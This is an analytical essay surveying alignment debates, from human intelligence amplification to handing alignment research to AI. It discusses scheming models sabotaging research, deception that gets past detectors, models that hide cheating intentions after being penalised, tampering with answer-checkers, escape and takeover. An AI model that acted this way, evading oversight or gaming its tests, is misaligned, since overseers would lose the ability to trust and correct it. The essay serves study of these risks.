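Nobody knows what IQ would count as a step or two beyond Einstein, and scores that high don't mean much. About one person in a million should score 171 or higher. The child of average parents would have to gain about 70 points to reach 171, and one round of selection provides about 7. The children of exceptional parents would start closer, though they tend to be less exceptional than their parents.

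Selection would do more for a whole population than for one family. If everyone used it and average IQ rose by 7 points with the same spread, people at the one-in-a-million level would become roughly nine times as common, though they would be no cleverer than people who already exist. One commenter on *New cause area* thought charities could raise IQ for less than a dollar a point by removing lead from children's surroundings. Benson-Tilsen called this a fantastic thing to do if true, but he mainly wants more very, very smart people, and the gains from removing lead end once it is gone.

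The plan therefore needs stronger methods. One is iterated embryo selection, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, select again, and repeat the cycle before any child was born. If every round added 7 points, ten rounds would add 70, though later rounds would probably add less because selection uses up genetic variety. A proposed shortcut, iterated meiotic selection, would select among cells more like eggs and sperm, without making an embryo each time. Scientists could also choose whole chromosomes or edit many genes at once.

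Millidge reported in 2025 that scientists could grow eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not yet in humans, and that making many edits reliably was still a major challenge. The figures above 300 rest on the assumption that the effects of genes simply keep adding up, and Millidge advises treating them with skepticism. A commenter worried that selecting hard for IQ might also make children less sociable and less happy. Benson-Tilsen replied that IQ has a slight positive correlation with autism (about 0.2) but tends to go with lower rates of other mental illnesses.

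Other methods would enhance adults. *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing* proposes editing large numbers of genes in a living brain. Its proponents expected to bring a treatment to market for 20 to 40 million dollars, while a commenter thought it would take 10 to 20 years just to prove the idea in mice. Sceptics doubt that it would do much in a fully developed brain. People have also suggested brain implants, ultrasound, feedback from brain scans, and drugs. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* prefers adult methods because they don't require waiting for children to grow up, but admits that apart from stimulants, most of the techniques people try don't work.

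*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, another essay by Carlsmith, covers whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would work but would take longer than the genetic methods and be very dangerous. Emulation would also make the comparison between humans and AI less clear, because people could copy, pause and speed up a human mind just as they can an AI.

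Benson-Tilsen's survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), opens with a table of numbers that he repeatedly says he made up. The field is small and has few reliable numbers. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (April 2026), he invited researchers to seek funding for projects ranging from chromosome engineering to ethics and financing.

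### Twenty years to grow up

An enhanced child would need perhaps 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. Benson-Tilsen says 15 to 20, since von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics by about age 20. Millidge also counts the time needed to develop the enhancement methods first, and estimates 40 to 50 years in all: 15 to 30 until the methods are ready for wide use, at least 20 more for the children to grow up, and some more for them to solve anything.

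Benson-Tilsen accepts that if AGI arrives within 15 years, genetic enhancement will be almost totally useless. He still thinks it is worth speeding up, and does a calculation to show why. Suppose that AGI has the same chance $h$ of arriving in any year, that its arrival would be fatal, and that enhanced people could make the world safe 40 years from now instead of 50. The earlier rescue saves us in the cases where AGI would have arrived during those ten years, which have a probability of

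$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}.$$

If the chance of AGI is 5% a year, this comes to about 5%, and at 10% a year it is about 1%. A one-point cut in the risk of human extinction would be an excellent result for a small field, but at 20% a year the figure falls to about one in 8,000. These figures also assume that the enhanced people succeed. If they have only a one in five chance, each figure must be divided by five.

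Methods for enhancing adults could in principle be much faster. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably drop his own work and join an effort to develop them if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without an effort that large, he expects adult enhancement to take decades too. No method has strong evidence behind it, and adult brains are less flexible than children's. Each experiment could also take a year or more to produce one data point about one volunteer, whereas geneticists can learn from the billions of people who already exist.

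Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Benson-Tilsen wants a halt first. He points out that if enhancement is the solution, achieving it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

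## The case for handing alignment research to AI

Enhancing humans would probably take decades, and the people who make the best case for handing alignment research to AI aren't counting on having that long. Several of them otherwise share much of the pessimists' outlook. Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, begins with a long list of agreements. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, possibly in a sudden coup. He expects little time to pass between weak AI and very strong AI. He also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how much people can learn before then, and how much AI can help them.

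### Help before danger

Christiano expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually. AI systems would start by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes. They could do a little of each long before they could double the speed of AI research. He thinks that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. To Christiano, Yudkowsky seems to imagine an AI that improves itself extremely fast before it is much use for anything else.

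Suppose people are ten years of ordinary research away from building dangerous AI. If AI makes all research five times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in two years, but alignment researchers still get ten years' worth of work done. If AI makes alignment research only twice as fast while other research still goes five times as fast, they get four years' worth done. So Christiano's argument works only if AI helps alignment research about as much as it helps other AI research. He also concedes that it "doesn't make the problem go away", because it isn't obvious why AI would solve alignment if humans can't.

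Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that people can't learn much from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can already produce small versions of alignment failures and try to fix them. He thinks having no second try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, which may proceed without a solution, but doesn't make the science that much harder.

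He responds similarly to Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might start deceiving its developers before the other problems have appeared. Researchers can study deception in advance, in weaker systems. If they solve it, they can study the later problems openly, and if they fail, people die and the later problems don't matter. The argument is neat, but it relies heavily on one solution, and a deceptive AI would benefit if that solution only seemed to work.

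Christiano also says that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives no examples and adds that his main hopes for alignment don't depend on this claim.

### Research that experiments can check

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* begins by comparing two ways to reach an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP, a safe AI researcher at least as good as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could succeed alone, they could therefore also succeed by building an MVP first, and probably sooner. They might also be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't solve the whole problem alone.

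That is a good reason to prefer an AI researcher to unaided human effort, but it doesn't show that either would succeed, and Yudkowsky and Soares think neither would. In a footnote, Carlsmith also replies to the joke about AI doing our alignment homework. He asks who set the homework, and points out that people rarely complain about getting AI to do our cancer research homework.

Carlsmith then sorts research by how people judge it. In some research, including much of the work of making AI more powerful, they only have to check whether a number improved, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they have to answer vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or an interpretation fits the other data. They still have a good record of answering these questions in physics and biology, because experiments keep testing their ideas and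 because they are fairly good at telling whether mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy, predicting the distant future and some political debates, where people often disagree for a very long time.

Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people judge it, not on how much imagination it took. Einstein's theory of relativity took great imagination, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

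Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science too. For example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it started to behave badly in other ways. When they punished a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it went on cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. Other researchers can repeat such experiments and test the explanations. They have better access to their subject than neuroscientists do, because they can inspect and change anything inside a model, and most experiments run at the speed of a computer. Even Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, has said that interpretability is work where "you can actually see the results and verify that they're good results".

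Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating this kind of research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found a way to make a model less deceptive, and that this method worked better than ideas from experienced researchers.

### From experiments to harder questions

Some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what an agent is, foreseeing new dangers and planning overall strategy. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of this research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP, an AI that helps with it, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If the MVP required such advances, the plan would be circular, because people would need AI help to build the AI that helps them.

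Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental work first, then use huge amounts of it to find out when people can trust AI on conceptual questions. One approach is to improve how people judge the work, with experiments like those the UK AI Security Institute later proposed. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce them. He also suggests simulating a simple civilisation, so that researchers could have an AI predict its future and then run the simulation to check.

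The other approach is to study the AI that produced the work. If an AI doesn't seem capable of inventing a detailed but false argument, that is some reason to believe its argument. This reason weakens as AIs become more capable. Researchers can also rely on checks that would catch only honest mistakes if they have good evidence that the AI isn't hiding flaws on purpose. They could look for such evidence by examining the model's internals. They could also train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't check.

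This is a partial answer to Wentworth and to the UK AI Security Institute, because it treats people's poor judgement as something researchers can measure and improve. The judges also need less skill than critics often assume, since they only have to recognise research as good as the best human work, not research by a superintelligence. But the approach still relies on the assumption that what works on string theory also works on alignment. Carlsmith also grants that someone must combine many experimental results into an estimate of how dangerous a model is, and that this is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues consider it one of the two tasks that are particularly hard to supervise.

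Carlsmith is also hopeful because companies need AI with good judgement for work outside alignment. An AI that flatters its users or cheats on its tests is also bad at developing drugs, so companies can make a lot of money by fixing these faults. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agreed that normal science also requires conceptual thinking, so companies will want AI to be good at it. He admits that the fixes could come too late, and that mistakes do more harm in alignment.

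### How Carlsmith thinks the plan could fail

Carlsmith claims only that there is "a real shot" at success, not that success is likely. The attempt could fail through poor judgement, and research by AI as good as top human experts might never be enough, however much of it there was.

Developers could also fail for more mundane reasons, which Carlsmith says worry him more directly. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to grade new work. Getting an AI to do a particular job well takes a lot of tedious effort, and a company might not bother. It might also refuse to devote enough computing power to the research, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. Or it might build a good alignment researcher only a few months before someone builds a much stronger AI. Carlsmith proposes only that developers do the work and slow down enough to make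 time for it.

Scheming would make everything harder, because a scheming AI could sabotage research in ways meant to escape notice for years, or hold back its best ideas. Physicists and biologists have a good record of catching errors, but they have rarely had many brilliant colleagues who wanted their research to fail. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith shares MIRI's worry that developers can't safely and directly test an AI's motives, and calls this the central difficulty.

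He thinks the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research may not be schemers. If they arrive soon, developers will probably have built them much like present models, which he didn't think were scheming in 2025. Much of the work also consists of limited tasks, and an AI may not need long-term goals of its own to do them.

### A chain of successors

Joshua Clymer's *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (September 2025) is a more direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Clymer takes their main argument to be that nobody can tell from an AI's training how it will behave once it is far more intelligent and, for example, controls an army.

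Clymer describes two ways this could still go well. In one, developers build an AI about as capable as the best people and so trustworthy that they could give it unlimited power. Such an AI would pass what Clymer calls the "god emperor test", meaning it would keep democratic institutions in power even if it could rule the world itself. Thousands of copies of it would then solve the rest of the alignment problem.

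Clymer thinks present training methods might be enough, because following instructions seems to carry over well to new situations. Models that learned to follow instructions when answering questions in English also followed them in other languages and when programming. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to humans, who invented contraception even though evolution shaped them to have children. Clymer replies that most people still want children. That is true, but if men cared mainly about spreading their genes, they would queue up to donate to sperm banks, and hardly any do.

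The god emperor test is very hard to pass. Clymer had a kind and apparently ethical college friend who said he would, given the option, kill everyone and replace them with a computer designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. So the other route starts with an AI that developers can trust much less. It only has to follow instructions reliably on machine-learning research that would take a human expert about a year, and people can still check whether it did. Developers then ask it to build a system they can trust with two-year tasks. That system builds one they can trust with work outside machine learning, such as leadership or diplomacy, and the process continues. Each system has to align only a slightly stronger successor.

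Clymer argues that an AI limited to one-year tasks can still judge a successor capable of two-year research tasks. Many copies of the weaker AI could divide up the checking. They could also test the successor on questions whose answers they know but have hidden from it, such as forecasts of events that have already happened.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a dangerously clever AI could solve alignment, but Clymer thinks agents trusted with one-year research tasks would be enough. Thousands of these agents might together be smarter than any genius and might well be able to take over, but Clymer doubts that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to. To take over, they would have to disobey instructions during work much like the work they had trained on, a much more familiar situation than being put in charge of an army.

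### Trust, control and drift

Clymer had already argued about this with Yudkowsky in February 2025, in the comments on Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). Clymer's example was an AI that imitates Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it build an imitation that can do six months of work, which builds one that can do a year, and so on up to many decades. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control those with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, with the people at the bottom supposedly still in charge. Clymer replied that the AI at the end could easily disobey the people at the start, so they wouldn't control it, but they would trust it because each system in the chain had good reason to trust the next.

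Even if every step is fairly safe, a long chain may not be. One reader of Clymer's later essay suggested giving alignment a 98% chance of surviving each step. It takes eight doublings to get from three months to 64 years, so the chance that alignment survives them all is

$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85.$$

If each step had a 90% chance of success, the whole chain would have only a 43% chance, assuming nobody repairs errors along the way. Clymer expects the AI systems to watch for errors, perhaps by keeping a varied group of researchers who make different mistakes and can correct one another. The "basin" of instruction-following refers to this idea that a partly aligned AI tends to produce a better-aligned one, as a ball in a bowl rolls back towards the middle.

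A simple model shows what the basin requires. Let $e_n$ be the amount of error in generation $n$. Each generation passes on a fraction $a$ of its error to the next, and a further amount $d$ creeps in:

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + d.$$

With no initial error and $d$ equal to 1, the error never rises above 2 if each generation corrects half of what it inherits ($a = 0.5$). If each generation instead makes inherited errors 10% worse ($a = 1.1$), the error passes 11 after eight generations and keeps growing. Clymer is in effect betting that $a$ stays below 1. Nobody knows whether it would, and $a$ could change as the systems became more capable.

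At some point people would also stop checking the work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) recommends letting AI take over almost all of this work only when its ability is slightly above the minimum needed. The AI would have to be free of scheming, wise, and good at confusing conceptual work where it gets little or no feedback. Carlsmith expects people to have the most trouble judging the last two.

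### A hundred thousand years of research

For the research itself, Clymer imagines running 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. In a year they would do

$$10{,}000 \times 10 = 100{,}000$$

researcher-years of work. A field of 1,000 people would need a century to put in the same hours. But each copy would experience only ten years, and no copy could build on more than ten years of earlier work by the others. If a solution needs thirty years of ideas, each depending on the one before, it will take three calendar years, and running a million copies wouldn't shorten that.

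Faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. If a training run takes a month, it will feel like ten months to a researcher who thinks ten times as fast. Carlsmith warns that some experiments on scheming might require training many large models from scratch, which would need a lot of computing power.

Clymer is unsure whether this limit on consecutive work is important. If it is, the AI systems could perhaps help arrange a national or international pause. A one-year pause would give them about ten more years of thinking, so the pause could be much shorter than the halt MIRI wants.

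A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* was more sceptical, arguing that some problems can't be split up. Several people who each have three months can't always do what one person could do in six, since each would have to explain everything important to the next. The research organisation Ought tried something similar in 2020, and Carlsmith reports that splitting up programming tasks was less efficient than giving them to one person. Clymer replied that the chain of imitations was only an illustration, and probably a very inefficient one. In practice, Clymer expected developers to train AI mostly on tasks with known answers, then add some training on harder tasks, with AI helping to judge the results.

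### Whether the first step assumes the answer

The most common complaint about Clymer's essay was that it begins by assuming an aligned AI. The commenter Vaniver said that the first route already requires a solution to alignment, and that the second basically does too. Vaniver also pointed out that Claude could not yet be relied on to do one-hour programming tasks without cheating, let alone one-year research projects. It is fairly easy to notice that a model has altered a test, but much harder to tell whether its change to another model makes that model obedient or just better at avoiding oversight.

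Clymer answered that people have to align one AI system themselves, but that it needn't be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. In Clymer's view, people won't have to check how a superintelligence builds a vast structure in space, because a slightly weaker superintelligence will have trained it, and a still weaker one will have trained that. Clymer thinks the first system can probably start this chain if it does its one-year tasks honestly. That depends mostly on whether early systems scheme, which Clymer thinks could go either way. Another commenter found it strange that Clymer had responded to the book's treatment of this plan in a footnote, and Clymer agreed and regretted writing the essay that way.

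I think Clymer's answer makes the problem smaller, because aligning a one-year research agent is a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence, and people can check much of the agent's work. But the essay gives little reason to expect the later steps to resemble the first. Vaniver argued that more capable systems bring different kinds of problems. For example, an AI supervisor that never makes up facts is better than one that does, but its accuracy hardly helps it stop another model from flattering people. Vaniver also compared alignment to computer security, where engineers have patched holes for decades and still find more, partly because new features keep creating them.

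In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Clymer said the main job left for humans was to prevent scheming. Someone asked what developers should do when they catch a model scheming, since training it to stop might only make it better at hiding its scheming. Another commenter suggested discarding the model and training a new one by a different method, using the scheming detector only to decide which models to keep.

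Suppose the detector catches 90% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. If half of the training methods produce schemers, a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being one. That chance would be about 50% if every schemer learned to fool the detector. But if 99% of the methods produce schemers, a model that passes still has about a 91% chance of being one. So the procedure is quite useful if Clymer is right that scheming is uncertain, but nearly useless if Yudkowsky is right to expect it.

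### Hubinger's middle position

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but takes little comfort from this because people can still understand what these models are doing. The misaligned models that researchers have found so far were easy to catch, for instance because they wrote down their bad intentions. Hubinger expects later models to hide such intentions better.

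In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would be catastrophic: 5 to 10% for learning to predict text, 10 to 15% for later training that accidentally brings out a bad character, and 20 to 25% for training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods. An AI that learns to run a business, for example, gets rewarded for gathering money and influence. By November 2025 he had lowered his estimate for text prediction to 1 to 5%, but said that developers hadn't yet done enough long-term training to test the third risk. If the three risks are independent and the other estimates haven't changed, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is about 29 to 39%, which is terrible but far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

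Hubinger calls the delegation plan "a very good plan" and says Anthropic should absolutely follow it. He still wants people to work on the hardest parts of alignment themselves. Automation will be gradual, so AI may still need a lot of human help when these problems arrive. Developers may also have to solve some of them just to align the AI researcher. People who haven't worked on these problems won't know what to ask the AI researcher to do, or how to tell whether it is doing well. And if companies are racing, there may not be time to do everything at the end.

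Wentworth could agree with most of that, especially the point about knowing what to ask for. Unlike him, Hubinger wants to automate the hard research as soon as possible, including how to read a model's thoughts and predict how training will change it. He also wants safeguards that make it hard for a misaligned AI to sabotage the work, as a backup if alignment fails.

### When to give the plan up

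Carlsmith is the clearest about what should make developers stop. If the AI systems meant for alignment research turn out to be scheming, he says, developers should first look for a different plan, such as holding back more capable AI. He allows one exception, which he calls scary. Developers might temporarily use schemers to learn enough to get rid of the scheming, but only for work they can check very thoroughly, and only if they can also make the AI do its best and keep it from escaping or manipulating people.

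Carlsmith would also change course if it became clear that no amount of expert-level research could solve alignment. People would then have to give up on superintelligence or turn to enhanced human researchers. He hopes automated experiments would help reveal this in time, which gives even a pessimist some reason to want them.

Christiano asked for predictions, arguing that if Yudkowsky's way of thinking really is backed by twenty years of experience, it should produce better forecasts than other people's. He offered to make competing ones. He didn't name a result that would make him give up on AI help, and neither do Hubinger and Clymer, though Clymer accepts that scheming could spoil the plan at the start.

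One reader of *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposed testing the basin directly. Developers would have agents of roughly human ability train successors to be better aligned than themselves, then measure whether alignment rose or fell over several generations. A steady fall would be strong evidence against Clymer's argument, but a steady rise would be harder to interpret because successors learning to scheme would also get better scores.

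## Whether AI can be useful enough to help without being dangerous

Christiano and Clymer both rely on AI becoming useful for research before it becomes dangerous. Such an AI might be safe because it is narrow, good at research but bad at what a takeover would require. Or it might be a general system that is still too weak to take over but can do a lot of research before its successors arrive. Yudkowsky is sceptical of both ideas, though he has made real concessions about each.

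### What research has in common with taking over

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed narrow AI with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in a written conversation that Soares moderated. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected AI to be doing most of the work at some point. He suggested that the first big job for a powerful AI could be to make progress on alignment faster than people can. This seemed relatively safe to him because it meant solving intellectual problems rather than trying to change the world.

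Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI changes the world. If a powerful AI designs a DNA sequence, it makes little difference whether the AI sends the sequence to a laboratory or a person reads it and emails it. He thought the danger came from the search that found the answer. A hard problem has a vast number of possible answers, nearly all of them bad. A system that reliably finds the good ones must be able to overcome obstacles, and Yudkowsky expected that ability to carry over from one purpose to another. He pointed out that human brains have a region for vision but none for designing cars. People design cars and prove theorems with general abilities that their ancestors used to chip stone axes and deal with one another.

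One reader of the conversation objected that humans could hardly have turned out otherwise, because evolution never selected anyone for proving theorems, so people who prove them have to reuse abilities that evolved for something else. A machine trained on theorems from the start might not have to. Ngo similarly argued that human brains evolved in tribes where seizing power was an advantage, and hardly evolved for science at all. He concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

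Yudkowsky broadly agreed with this, but said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will always overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. He couldn't say clearly what they have in common. He had tried to explain it before with little success, and thought people might need to work through exercises that he hadn't managed to devise. He may still be right, but his argument is hard to assess when he thinks he can't get its central part across.

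Barnett and Gillen (2024) make this argument more fully in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. They consider AI that can do original science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They expect that making alignment research about 30 times as fast, which is their standard for useful help, would be equally hard.

Nobody knows the steps of such a project in advance, so developers can describe it only by its outcome. A person can teach a machine to bake a cake by listing every action, but nobody can write that list for curing cancer. The project will also run into obstacles that nobody foresaw. The AI can't have a memorised response to each of them, so it has to work out new responses as it goes, by considering which actions would still lead to the outcome. Barnett and Gillen call such an AI approximately consequentialist.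 In the pure case, once you know how things turned out, knowing what the AI did tells you nothing more about whether it reached its goal:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{outcome, actions}) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{outcome}).$$

A rule such as "always act kindly" differs from a goal because whether the AI has followed it depends on the actions themselves. Barnett and Gillen accept that a real AI could have such rules as well as goals, but they think simple rules are easy to get around. An AI that never says anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell, and the better it is at getting past obstacles, the more of these loopholes it will find.

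Soares offered *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) as part of an explanation of where plans like OpenAI's fail. It applies the same reasoning to deception. Developers might train an AI until it no longer has any thoughts that look deceptive. But if deceiving them would help with its task, a good problem-solver may still arrive at the deception through a series of thoughts that each look innocent.

A research AI also has to learn, which could undo some of its training. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random numbers to do calculations that are otherwise too hard. An AI doing comparable work would have to notice what it was missing and then learn or invent it. Barnett and Gillen imagine developers who punish an AI in training whenever it tampers with the program that checks its answers. The developers hope the AI will come to care about not cheating, but it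 might instead come to falsely believe that tampering doesn't work. It would then behave like an AI that cared about not cheating until it learned during its research that tampering can work.

Barnett and Gillen argue that the skills that make an AI a good researcher would also help it escape, because both tasks require working out how a complicated system behaves from limited, indirect evidence. They expect escape to be extremely difficult, and they grant that close monitoring would hinder escape much more than research. But they aren't sure that escaping would be much harder than the research itself.

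Their argument is probably weakest where it infers what one AI needs from what a whole project needs. A project may require many skills, but no single mind has to have them all. Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build a bomb.

### Services, predictors and Scientist AI

Eric Drexler defended this sort of division of labour in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could eventually provide any service people wanted, including the design of better AI, without any single system being a general agent with long-term goals. Each system would have a limited task and limited time and resources to do it. One might propose designs, a second criticise them and a third run tests, with people deciding how to combine their work.

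Drexler's proposal suggests that AI research can be automated without first building an automated researcher, but developers may not do it that way. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky recalled an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected developers to train separate systems for many subjects. Yudkowsky had argued that systems would be more general, and GPT-3 turned out to be even more general than he had expected. Developments since then have mostly supported his view. The leading developers sell general models, and the same model may write code, summarise papers and prove theorems.

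People can still give a general model a small job, let it see only what it needs, and start afresh for the next one. This preserves part of Drexler's idea, but the limits then come from how people run the system rather than from what it can do. They therefore have to hold even if the system tries to get around them.

Ngo hoped that training would impose some limits. He imagined an AI that had learned to carry out experiments lasting hours or days, but would lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky thought such limits were worth having. If he had to use a dangerous AI, he would raise the limit slowly and stop at the lowest level that did the job. But he wouldn't count on training to provide the limits. He mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens, or pieces of words, that could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised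 by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said that even a hundredfold increase wouldn't have surprised him. If working time stretched in the same way, an AI trained on one-day projects might keep going for ten days, or even a hundred.

Ngo also suggested that an AI might understand the world very well without acting in it. GPT-3 could reason about many subjects but wasn't much of an agent. His hope was reasonable in 2021, before developers turned their models into agents. The models could presumably have remained pure predictors if nobody had wanted them to act.

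An AI could be limited to writing plans for people to read, or to planning only for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the second kind might be a little safer, but anyone could describe the real world to it as though it were imaginary, and it would then produce a plan for the real world. He also asked how the system would choose which plans to show. If it had learned to pick the ones that people approve of, it would be pursuing approval as an outcome. Even if developers avoided that, a plan powerful enough to be useful would still have powerful effects when people followed it.

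The reader who raised the point about evolution and theorems also thought Yudkowsky was overstating the importance of the fact that all outputs affect the world. A program that plays Pac-Man affects the world too, but its best strategies are harmless. On this view, the danger depends on the subject the AI is thinking about and whether people get in the way of its goals there. That seems right, but alignment research is very different from Pac-Man because its subject is AI systems and the people who oversee them.

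The most developed proposal for a predictor comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who now works on its risks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and has no goals about what should happen. One part produces theories that could account for the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Because the system keeps several theories in play, it should be able to indicate when it is uncertain. Researchers could consult it, including about AI safety. They could also use it to guard an ordinary agent, by having it estimate how likely each proposed action is to do serious harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

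In theory, Scientist AI avoids one of the problems that Yudkowsky raised, because its developers would reward it for explaining the data and not for pleasing people. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky had considered a similar AI that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. He called this more dangerous than mathematics but maybe less dangerous than science in which the AI chooses its own experiments. He objected that he couldn't think of anything such an AI could do that would save the world.

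That objection has less force if people don't need the AI to save the world by itself. A trustworthy adviser could be valuable even if people had to do everything else. But answering some questions could still require general reasoning. If researchers ask Scientist AI to predict what a brilliant alignment researcher would write next, it can answer well only if something inside it can do that researcher's thinking. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about using a text predictor for the job. Someone also has to choose the experiments, and leaving that to people limits the work to human speed, while leaving it to the AI means it is planning again.

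### One test for deception, stage by stage

Some research tasks need little general reasoning. Suppose a team wants to find out whether a new model lies to its developers. (This breakdown is illustrative and doesn't come from any of the people above.) The team needs to know what earlier researchers tried, and a search tool can find most of that. It also needs code to run the test a few thousand times and count the results, which a coding tool could write without being told what the test is for. Neither job requires much more than one of Drexler's services.

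But before anyone can write the code, the team has to decide what to look for. A model may say something false because it is mistaken, because it thinks the user wants a story, or because it is trying to mislead. To tell these apart, the team needs a hypothesis about what the model believes and wants, and forming one takes general reasoning. Yudkowsky gave this as one reason science is a more dangerous job for an AI than proving theorems, since a scientist has to form ideas about the real world.

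Next the team has to invent a situation in which the model has a reason to lie, seems likely to get away with it, and doesn't realise it is being tested. The natural way to do this is to work out what a deceiver would check before lying and make sure those checks reveal nothing suspicious, which means planning against another mind. An AI that did this well would know a great deal about how to recognise a test and pass it dishonestly. It might never use that knowledge, but it could hardly design the test without it.

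Research usually runs into problems. The model may refuse to take part, half the transcripts may be ambiguous, or the team may use up its computing budget. A good researcher looks for another way, and so would a good AI agent, but the agent might choose a prohibited one unless it had also learned which ways were off limits. Choosing a follow-up experiment requires more planning, because the best one is the one whose result would best distinguish between the remaining explanations.

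In the end, people have to understand the result. Barnett and Gillen point out that explaining something takes almost the same skills as misleading people. Both require knowing which comparisons people find convincing and where their knowledge is weak.

The team could keep all these stages and give AI only the searching and coding. Wentworth works roughly like this, and it seems fairly safe, but the work the team keeps limits how much time AI can save (Amdahl's law). To finish a 120-hour study 30 times as fast, the speed-up Barnett and Gillen have in mind, the team would have to do its own share in four hours, even if the AI's share took no time. Four hours isn't long to choose a hypothesis, design the situation and read the doubtful transcripts. The team could save time by approving whatever the AI recommended at each stage, but Barnett and Gillen argue that if people don't understand the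 problem and defer to the AI, it is in effect directing its own work.

Narrow AI can help, but only modestly. A plan to delegate thousands of years of research a week to AI needs the AI to do the general reasoning too, and depends on such an AI still being too weak to take over.

### A useful level below the dangerous one

Let $u$ be the level of ability at which AI becomes useful enough for alignment research, and $d$ the level at which a misaligned AI could take over. If $u$ is below $d$, there is a window between them. If ability rises by $r$ a year, the window lasts

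$$\frac{d-u}{r}$$

years. This is a simplification, since no single number measures ability, but it separates several disagreements that people often run together. They disagree about how fast AI is improving, about what a takeover would require, and about what counts as useful enough.

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky guessed that AI would stay weirdly close to human level for less than five years before somebody could turn it into something that would destroy the world. MIRI gives examples of how short such a period can be. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and was far better than any human after three days. MIRI says AI also spent little or no time at the level of top human experts in predicting protein structures.

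Ngo drew a more hopeful lesson from similar examples. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he observes that AI has met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. AlphaGo Zero passed the best humans in three days and has never been a threat to anyone, because it only plays Go. The delegation plan therefore depends on the time between AI becoming good at research and becoming able to take over, rather than on how long it stays at human level in one skill. Board games provide little evidence about the length of that gap.

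Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research a lot before it is dangerous, while Yudkowsky expects very little time between AI becoming useful for that research and becoming dangerous. Still, Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI about as clever as the "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, probably wouldn't destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level, but he doubted that anyone could save the world with the weaker one.

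A lot therefore depends on how useful the AI has to be. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023), which draws heavily on conversations with Christiano, describes a scenario in which humanity avoids disaster without being especially competent. Karnofsky thinks training AI in roughly the usual way is likely, though not certain, to be dangerous by default. If developers did end up with aligned, roughly human-level AI, it would probably change the world so much that almost any outcome would be possible. The AI in this scenario doesn't have to produce a complete solution to alignment straight away.

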